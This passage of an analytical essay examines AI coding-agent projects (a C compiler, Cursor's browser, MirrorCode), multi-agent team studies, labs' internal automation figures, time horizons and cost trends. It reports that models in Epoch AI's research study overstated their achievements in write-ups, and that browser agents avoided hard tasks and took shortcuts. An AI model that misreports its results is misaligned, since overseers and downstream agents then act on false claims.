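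The model and the goal hadn't changed, so the new way of splitting the job made the difference. A person had thought of it, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can finish a large project once it is divided into pieces with a good test for each, but weaker evidence that they can work out how to divide it.

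The compiler also had faults that the agents couldn't fix. Its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. One piece of start-up code for Linux came out at over 60 kilobytes when the limit was 32, so GCC compiled that part instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but the changes frequently broke something else. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, found the design coherent but doubted that the compiler would do as well beyond its tests. Lattner created LLVM, on which many modern compilers are built, and the doubt fits how the agents worked, since they chose what to fix largely by which tests failed.

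### A browser built by 2,000 agents

Cursor's project is a better test of whether agents can divide the work themselves. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin began with agents of equal rank that claimed tasks through one shared file. Some held their claims too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Lin then removed the locks, but the agents avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Carlini's agents also had equal rank. They may have done better because each claim had its own file and the failing tests made the next task obvious.

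A hierarchy solved most of these problems. Planner agents studied the code, created tasks, and could appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker agent did its own task without talking to the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Lin also tried an integrator agent to control quality and settle conflicts, but dropped it because it held up the work and the workers could settle conflicts themselves.

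*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. The longest run lasted about a week, and Lin could stop it but not steer it. If all 2,000 agents had to communicate with each other, there would be about two million links, compared with 1,999 in a tree where each agent deals only with the planner above it. This is probably a large part of why the hierarchy could grow so big.

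The agents wrote over a million lines of code. Lin gives no cost but says they used trillions of tokens. Carlini paid an average of about $9 per million tokens for the compiler. Even at a tenth of that price, one trillion tokens would cost more than 40 times as much as the compiler did.

Two days after Cursor announced the project, a programmer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that none of the last 100 versions of the code compiled cleanly. A week later, Lin showed Willison a version that could load Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, because one agent had disabled JavaScript support while others were still writing it.

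Lin told Willison that the broken versions were a deliberate trade-off. If every change had to compile, agents would spend their time waiting for each other. Small errors usually disappeared within a few changes, and the number of errors stayed steady instead of growing. This is a reasonable way to work quickly, but it leaves the program nearly always broken somewhere, so somebody eventually has to stop and produce a clean version. The critic was right that Cursor should have published one with its announcement, because the number of lines doesn't show whether the code works.

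Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo and posts as polyglotfacto, also criticised the design. He found that the agents' browser did not schedule screen updates the way the web standard specifies. The agents had copies of the official standards in the project and often referred to them in the code. They could also compare screenshots with reference images, and the Rust compiler caught many mistakes. Terzian argued that turning a web standard into a working design takes human judgement. A narrower explanation is that a written specification is less useful than a test, because an agent can misread a specification and carry on, while a failing test at least shows that something is wrong.

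Lin also hadn't specified which parts the agents should write themselves, so they used an existing library for some of the page layout. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents that were building one.

embedding-shapes then built a rival browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, about an eightieth of what Cursor's agents had written by then. Willison tried it on his own blog and found everything in the right place except for one missing image.

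Cursor's project was more ambitious, and the single agent had a talented engineer directing it throughout. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that a single agent without such help was overwhelmed by the job. One person who understood browsers could apparently replace all the planners and judges, at least for a basic browser. That undermines the idea that such a project needs a large team of agents, but it suggests that the planners were doing work a person would otherwise have had to do.

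### One agent working for 19 days

The strongest results from later in 2026 came from agents working alone. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The agent can run the original any number of times, read its documentation and see all but about a third of the tests. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the hidden ones.

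Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. On one of the largest programs, a single run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

Clark reported in *Import AI 466* in July that models had produced at least one perfect copy of 17 of the 25 programs, and a copy that passed over 99% of the tests for four more. They did worst on ruff, which checks and tidies Python code. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 leads the public leaderboard with a score of 56%. The leaderboard is stricter because it leaves out the small programs and averages over repeated attempts.

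The original programs' code is public, so it may have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI can't rule out that this helped, but the models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had apparently memorised.

No context window can hold 19 days of work, so Epoch AI used a simple scaffold that compresses the earlier part of a run whenever it gets too long. The agent then continues from the shortened record. MirrorCode is therefore also evidence that shorter stretches of work can add up to a long project, though one agent does them in sequence, so there is no need to merge the work of several agents.

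### One agent against several on the same task

None of these projects had a proper comparison between a team and a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one with nine models and six benchmarks. They kept the instructions, tools and total computing the same, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **independent**: the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without checking them;
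- **centralised**: a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results;
- **decentralised**: the agents debate with each other until they agree;
- **hybrid**: a lead agent is in charge, but the workers also talk to each other.

The average success rates were:

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
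| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did far better at financial research because the work splits easily into separate parts. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could look at its operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

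The result in Minecraft was the opposite. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the rest. Their messages used computing that a single agent could have used for thinking. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, teamwork made almost no difference (−0.3%).

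The study's best-known figures are that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, centralised teams on 54% and single agents on 53%. A lead agent that checks the work therefore seems to prevent most of the extra failures, but on average it didn't make a team better than one agent. It did help with some kinds of mistake, such as leaving out facts already established, which happened at a rate of 16% to 25% with single agents and 8% in centralised teams.

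Kim and colleagues found that teams add little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Of their findings, this one held up best in the statistical checks, and it fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. However, they used only 20 tasks from each of those two benchmarks, so small differences in those rows of the table mean very little.

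The tasks were also tiny. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, while the compiler agents wrote an average of about 70,000 tokens in each of nearly 2,000 sessions. Every team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member of a bigger team had less to use. The study is good evidence against splitting small jobs, but it provides little evidence about jobs too big for one agent.

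Kim and colleagues used their results to predict how well teams of newer models would find information on the web, and were off by about six percentage points on average. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and in larger teams coordination pushed that number back up. This result is about token use, and doesn't show that teams of eight build the best applications. The best number of agents probably depends on how many separate pieces a job has, so eight for a small application doesn't conflict with hundreds for a browser.

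### How teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study what went wrong when seven multi-agent systems attempted more than 200 tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | An agent ignores the task's requirements or repeats finished steps |
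| Poor cooperation between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask for missing information or ignores what another has found |
| Checking | 23.5% | Nobody checks the result properly |

Only the failures in the middle group necessarily involve teamwork. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or fail to check its work, so about two-thirds of these failures might have happened without a team. The agents ran on models that are now very old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, and the share of failures in each group may have changed too.

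Teams whose members belong to different owners have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private information. Some of the earlier failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't happen to them. But a team may never discover that one of its members has the ability it needs, a failure with no counterpart in the 2025 list. This matters for the "patchwork AGI" that Tomašev and colleagues describe, because agents in an open market would have to find each other before they could combine their skills.

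### What the successful jobs had in common

Most of the jobs that went well divided cleanly into pieces, had a ready-made test, and let each agent work without knowing much about the rest of the project. These features often occur together, but some of the failures help distinguish their effects.

Many agents working on one job need both a good test and a good way to divide the work. The Linux kernel had a clear test, since it either worked or didn't, but the team got stuck until Carlini found a way to divide the job. Minecraft also has a clear test, but each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The browser's planners divided the work so well that most changes didn't conflict, but the checks were weaker, and the result was worse.

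When Cursor used agents to move its own program from one interface library to another, the old version already showed how everything should behave, and the company had automatic tests. Over more than three weeks, the agents added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The result passed the early tests, though Lin said it still needed careful review.

An exact specification seems to make a large difference even without a team. In a February 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. METR estimated the best model's time horizon at 12 hours on METR's own tasks, which are less precisely specified. If Cotra was right, exact specification increased the time horizon at least eightfold. For the same reason, the compiler and MirrorCode provide little evidence about projects in which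 people don't yet know what they want.

### Will better models make teams unnecessary?

Some people expect elaborate teams of agents to be a temporary fix, because agents that can work for longer need fewer handovers. If each handover has a 5% chance of losing something essential, agents that can work for 80 hours would split a 1,000-hour project into 13 pieces and get through all 12 handovers safely only 54% of the time. Agents that can work for 500 hours would need one handover, which would go well 95% of the time.

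The evidence mostly supports this. A team adds little when one agent already does well, and MirrorCode's agents rebuilt large programs alone. When Carlini tried the compiler project with earlier models, Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program. Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, could produce one that did. Many of Lin's improvements came from removing parts of the system, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for programming.

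But a team can still be much faster. The compiler took 16 agents two weeks, so one agent working at the same pace would have needed up to 32 weeks. Cursor's 2,000 agents did 38 years of single-agent work in a week, although much of it was probably wasted. Even if a single agent could eventually finish a browser, 38 years would be too long to wait.

Better models also lead people to attempt bigger jobs. If a new model can do 90% of week-long projects alone, a team won't help much with those, but the same model may rarely finish a year-long project without a team. On this view, the point at which a team becomes useful moves to longer jobs but never disappears. Kim and colleagues' 45% rule is consistent with that, but they tested it only on very short tasks.

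A fair test would give a team and a single agent the same budget for one of the MirrorCode programs that no model has rebuilt perfectly. The single agent should have no time limit, so the team can't win just by being faster. If the team still did better, organising many runs would add something that a longer run couldn't.

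## Does success on tests carry over to real work?

MirrorCode's agents worked for up to 19 days on programs whose output a computer could check exactly. Most employees get vaguer tasks, often from people who don't know in advance what a good answer looks like. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well agents do the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. The agents do much worse than you would expect from METR's time horizons, and people disagree about why.

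### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In March 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 23% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. By October the rate was 46%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes these figures from a report OpenAI published in November. It also reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

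In September, OpenAI had explained how it measured success. An "agentic classifier", which is itself an AI agent, judged whether researchers got what they had asked for. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, without timing anyone. It left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a lot. If the classifier leaves 30 of 100 tasks unclassified and marks 46% of the other 70 as successes, it has found 32 successes. The true rate for all 100 could be anything from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the 30 succeeded. The unclassified tasks probably include many that depend on judgment, because a poor choice of experiment may leave no trace, while a failed program leaves an error message.

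Agents also succeed more often when people can help. In the September data, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If that was also true in March, when agents finished 13% of such tasks alone, they finished more than 26% when people could correct them.

The tasks given to agents also changed, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, raising the share of checks from 10% to 39% would lift the overall success rate from 30% to 46%, even if the agents themselves did not improve.

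Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI saw notable growth in the monitoring of runs between January and August. But it found that researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level work, which would lower the success rate. The doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to these researchers, but weaker evidence about how much the agents themselves improved.

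### Turning the success rates into horizons

METR's curve can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is about 5.7 hours. A curve through the two success rates for each month gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
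| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks, and the 80% horizon hardly changed. But a curve through two points is very sensitive to small errors. If agents had finished 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, and the 80% horizon would have roughly tripled.

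The horizon's level is less sensitive than its trend to errors in the two October rates. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, or a working week, which is about 18 times the 2.2 hours inside OpenAI. No plausible error in those rates would close that gap.

### How the other laboratories count

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI writes most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute.

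The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. To calculate this share, Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies because they measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its AI research work, including what people didn't delegate. Google's 88% includes changes that needed only a little steering. An agent that writes a whole program after one correction would count as a success under Anthropic's measure but not under OpenAI's measure of unassisted work.

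OpenAI also asked its staff how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer among 101 people was 40%. The AI Futures Project's layoff test for an Automated Coder would require them to give up *all* the software engineers. By that standard the agents were a bit less than halfway there, though people may give up more colleagues in a hypothetical question than they would in practice.

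In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI asked about from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests agents had started to contribute ideas as well as code, at least when working with people.

### Naam's argument

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the internal figures show that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He uses the 80% horizon because an agent that fails half the time isn't much of a replacement for an employee. The method he criticises implies that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts them at about 12 and 9 minutes. Faisal gives an adjusted figure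 of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

The ratios are smaller when Naam compares each company's internal result with the horizon predicted for the model that produced it. The predicted horizon is then 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The ratios are higher for the original *AI 2027* scenario, at 111 and 114.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did. According to Faisal, the gap has roughly tripled since June.

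He blames the tests more than the people who made them. A test that a program can score needs tasks with clear instructions and a clear result, so it leaves out most of what makes real work messy. If developers train models on similar tasks, scores can rise quickly without much change in how the models handle everyday work. OpenAI's own report supports part of this. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

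### How much of the gap is real?

The 26.7 hours is an estimate based on models' combined benchmark scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a direct measurement. A forecaster can fit a line relating older models' index scores to their METR horizons, then use it to estimate a newer model's horizon. Horizons grow exponentially along that line, so small errors become large ones, and an estimate that is two doublings too high gives a horizon four times too long.

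The 133-fold gap may be too large. If Astra's 50% horizon is four to ten times its 80% horizon, as with the models Metavert lists, its 80% horizon should be between 4 and 10 hours. That is 20 to 50 times Naam's figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI. Naam could fairly answer that forecasters use the same reconstruction, which is one of his objections, and that a 20-fold gap is still very large.

Another reply is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. Test designers try to remove tasks like these, but a researcher often can't tell that a task is impossible until somebody has tried it.

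Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If a quarter of all requests are impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 75%, so it has no 80% horizon. Removing that quarter from OpenAI's October figures would raise the success rates to 61% and 47%. The 50% horizon would then rise from 2.2 hours to nearly five, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to almost an hour. The increase in the 80% horizon would explain a factor of about three and a half, but would leave most of Naam's factor of 33 unexplained.

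People may also delegate what they find hard. Someone who can fix a chart in five minutes will probably just do it, because explaining the job to an agent takes nearly as long. The short jobs that reach an agent may then be the awkward ones, such as a bug the person has already failed to fix. This fits the empty office hours at OpenAI, where researchers used to bring problems they couldn't solve alone. The effect would be strongest on short tasks, which largely determine the 80% horizon.

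The bias can also make agents look better, because researchers who distrust agents' judgment will keep the judgment tasks for themselves. Nobody can say which effect is larger without knowing which tasks people chose not to delegate.

The two kinds of horizon may also measure time differently. METR times people who are new to a piece of software, while OpenAI's researchers work on code they know well. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task there might take one of METR's newcomers a full day. If newcomers need five times as long, this difference and the correction for impossible tasks would together explain a factor of about 17 out of the 33. The numbers in both corrections are invented but modest, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole gap as a failure of the agents.

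Anthropic's models may be further ahead, in which case figures from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do at work, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the lack of transparency irresponsible. Even if Anthropic's reasons are good, outsiders shouldn't conclude from evidence they can't see that the gap has closed.

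These replies support METR's horizon as a measure of ability more than as a predictor of how agents will do in an office. Real jobs include impossible requests and depend on knowledge that only long-serving employees have. A company that replaced its researchers with agents would still face both. If AGI means an agent that can take over a researcher's work, the lower figures are closer to correct.

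METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that avoided the problem of what people choose to delegate by giving everyone the same job. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times faster. But a script's running time is very easy to measure, so the result is weak evidence about jobs where people have to argue over what counts as better.

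### Tasks that need judgment

METR added some of those jobs to its tests in November. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These failures have little to do with task length. Reading and grading an argument probably takes a person minutes, yet models that can do a week of programming did it worse than people. Designing an evaluation takes longer, but the hard part is noticing that a sensible-looking test will measure the wrong thing. No program can check for this, and even an expert may find out only after running several models through the test.

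Models are getting better at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task, while Claude Opus 5.5 now reaches "borderline above the bar". Both this rating and the finding that the model produced nothing useful can be true only if the bar is lower than the standard for work METR would actually use.

A few judgment tasks can't give a reliable rate of progress. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and "especially to quantify". Reviewers can also be strict about other people's work, as the maintainers in METR's study of software changes were. The rejection of an AI's design is therefore much stronger evidence when the same reviewers have also judged people's designs without knowing which are which.

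### Inventing a method and answering an open question

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method, and both had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the method, so the task partly tested whether they could build it from memory.

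Each experiment shows whether a training method works, so the models could measure every idea they tried, and the lack of a checker can't explain these results. But the models can't tell from a poor score what would work better, and each attempt costs money and takes time. A failed test in a coding task usually points to a particular fault, whereas a disappointing training run may have many possible causes. A definition that divides work only into "verifiable" and "not verifiable" would put inventing a training method in the same group as fixing a bug, which would hide most of the difference between them.

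The models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. This is a serious problem for organising many short tasks into a long one, because a manager agent would use such reports to decide what to do next. If one worker claims to have matched the human method when it has made only 2% of the progress, every later worker starts from a false result.

Kirgis and co-authors gave agents even more freedom in a July 2026 paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* According to the team's account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to state their main research questions. Agents then tried to answer those questions, with thousands of dollars in credits for using AI models. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

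The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. OpenAI researchers similarly said that their agents write code well but make poor choices. Open-ended research requires trying promising ideas, dropping them when the evidence goes against them, and sometimes changing the question. A list of passed tests can't show whether an agent did this well.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and their authors may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Leading conferences also reject most papers written by people. The study is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 couldn't be trusted to do this kind of research alone, but it can't show how far behind they were, because a nearly publishable paper and a hopeless one would both be rejected.

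### One horizon or several

The simplest definition by task length uses a single number, such as a one-month horizon. A single number would work if progress on tasks with clear answers soon spread to everything else. Ngo guessed something similar, that the gaps between kinds of work would be shorter than people thought.

The evidence so far favours using several numbers rather than one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a version of WeirdML in which models have no outside tools, but it had too little earlier data to be sure. If developers train models on whatever they can check, we would expect the horizon on checkable work to grow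 fast, and other abilities may not be growing at the same rate.

Grouping tasks by the kind of feedback an agent gets seems better than grouping them by subject. Programming includes jobs with a complete set of tests, jobs where a colleague can tell within an hour whether the result is right, and design decisions that nobody can judge for a year. An agent might have a horizon of a week on the tested jobs and a few hours on those a colleague checks.

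For design decisions and other judgment tasks, a horizon may be the wrong measure. It only makes sense if an agent does well on short tasks and gets worse as they get longer. If models fail at marking a short argument, fitting a curve won't reveal a length at which they become reliable. It would be more informative to report how often experts accept work by models and by people, as METR did with software changes.

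The choice of measure changes a forecast by well over a year. A definition of AGI might require a 50% success rate on work that takes a person a month, or about 167 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours in September 2026, so it would pass 167 hours in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. OpenAI's internal figures put the horizon at 2.2 hours in October. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 to 5 months, it will reach a month of work between late summer 2028 and spring 2029. Both forecasts assume that current trends continue, and neither covers the research questions on which Kirgis and co-authors' agents failed.

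## What scale adds, and what it cannot buy

A forecast that AI will be able to do a month of human work by spring 2027 is incomplete without a price. Suppose a programmer does that work for £8,000, and the first AI system that can do it costs £80,000 to run. A bank might pay that in an emergency, but hardly anyone else would, and programmers would keep their jobs. If the system cost £80 to run, a corner shop could commission its own software. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own products, saying that better models let a business fix processes that used to take too much specialist time.

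The system has the same abilities at both prices, so a definition of AGI without a price limit can't distinguish a curiosity from a major change in the labour market. Ngo's (t,n)-AGI has this problem because it specifies how many people a system must beat but not how much the system can cost to run. The simplest limit is a skilled person's wage, which Todd includes in his version of the remote worker definition and which the system exceeds at £80,000.

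The £80,000 system might not fail for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the system would cost about £6,150 after one year and would pass, though it couldn't do anything new.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to an estimate for Epoch AI based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but only about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from threefold to 1,000-fold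 a year, so the 13-fold figure is a rough average.

A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post objected that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another suggested that AI companies are selling at a loss, which would make the technology look cheaper than it is.

### The budget at which people win

METR (2026) compared people and agents at different budgets on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. Interviews with two regular contributors implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. METR then had agents try to improve on the March record.

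GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. METR calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it achieves as much as people would for the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, so the best agent would beat people on a budget of $1,000 but lose to them on one of $10,000.

Even if an agent beats people on a $1,000 budget, running it ten times is not a good way to spend $10,000. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement is like someone who can reach only the low branches, and a second picker of the same height would find no apples left there.

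The dollar figures are uncertain because METR had little evidence about human costs. But on two earlier benchmarks, agents also did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. If agents stop falling behind as budgets grow, they will have no expenditure horizon, because people will never catch up. METR links that point to Cotra's parity threshold.

Cheaper models would help less than the 13-fold figure suggests. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, so even a free model would have cut the cost of those runs by only 10% to 30%. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, so a better set-up could reduce the experiments' share.

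### What 3.1 agent-workdays measure

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, including agents started by other agents. The ratio measures running time, so it doesn't show that the agents did three times as much research as the people. An agent that spends ten hours repeating a failed fix adds far more to the total than one that finds the right fix in ten minutes.

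In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. METR values skilled labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, $600 would buy half a day of a person's work and $7,000 would buy nearly six days. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, so these amounts overstate its costs.

By November, top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use at the same customer prices. So although a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, researchers are using enough more of it, or better models, to raise the total value of their use. This growth can't continue for long, since a year of monthly doubling would turn $600 a day into about $2.5 million.

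### Three ways to use many copies

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. How much they would add depends on how people use them.

A million copies can help a million customers at once. Each job needs no more checking than it would with one copy, but the total amount of checking grows with the number of jobs. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a million jobs produce 20,000 wrong answers, and somebody has to find them or accept the damage. Copies also share weaknesses, so unlike a million clerks, they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

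**Many attempts at one job** need a checker to pick out the best one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of including a right answer, but someone who picks one at random still has only a 10% chance of choosing a right one. A mediocre checker also limits the benefit. If it passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, only about 53% of the answers that pass will be right, and making more attempts won't raise that share.

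**Running parts of one job in parallel** saves calendar time, but it requires a checker that can test the combined result, because parts that pass their own tests may not work together. It also requires a good way to divide the job, which Carlini's 16 agents lacked when they all fixed the same Linux bug.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays combines all three uses. It could rise because researchers delegate more jobs or because agents make more attempts at the same jobs.

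### Amdahl's law

More copies speed up only the parts of a job that agents can do. Amdahl's law, which began as an argument about parallel computers, gives the limit. If agents take over a share p of the working time and do that part s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90 hours of a 100-hour job become instant, the other ten hours remain, so the job goes at most ten times faster, however many agents work on it.

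| Share of the job that agents take over | Speed-up if agents are ten times faster | Speed-up if agents are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If agents work instantly, automating the first 90% of a job makes it ten times faster, and automating the next 9% makes it ten times faster again. A company could therefore see modest gains for a long time and then very large ones, without any sudden jump in what its agents can do.

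The law assumes that the job stays the same, but people tend to do more of whatever has become easier. Kwa (2026) tried to allow for this in the case of Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, a sensible researcher would at most double their code, because any more would be useless. An eightfold increase suggests that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, or that people are writing a lot of code they hardly need.

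Kwa's basic model takes the first view and multiplies the two kinds of work together:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If researchers produce eight times as much code and their other work doesn't change, output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the gain per researcher to the power of 0.55, so research as a whole goes about 1.8 times faster (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain per researcher.

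These are personal estimates, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with them. AI may also write longer code for the same result. A rough correction for this, and for AI being less helpful with important code, lowers the gain per researcher from 2.8 to about 2. A commenter on Kwa's post described a problem that is harder to measure: easily produced code makes it quicker to test product ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

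### The O-ring argument

Amdahl's law is about time, while the "O-ring" argument in economics is about quality. Michael Kremer, who proposed it in 1993, named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the value of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step ruins the good work on the others.

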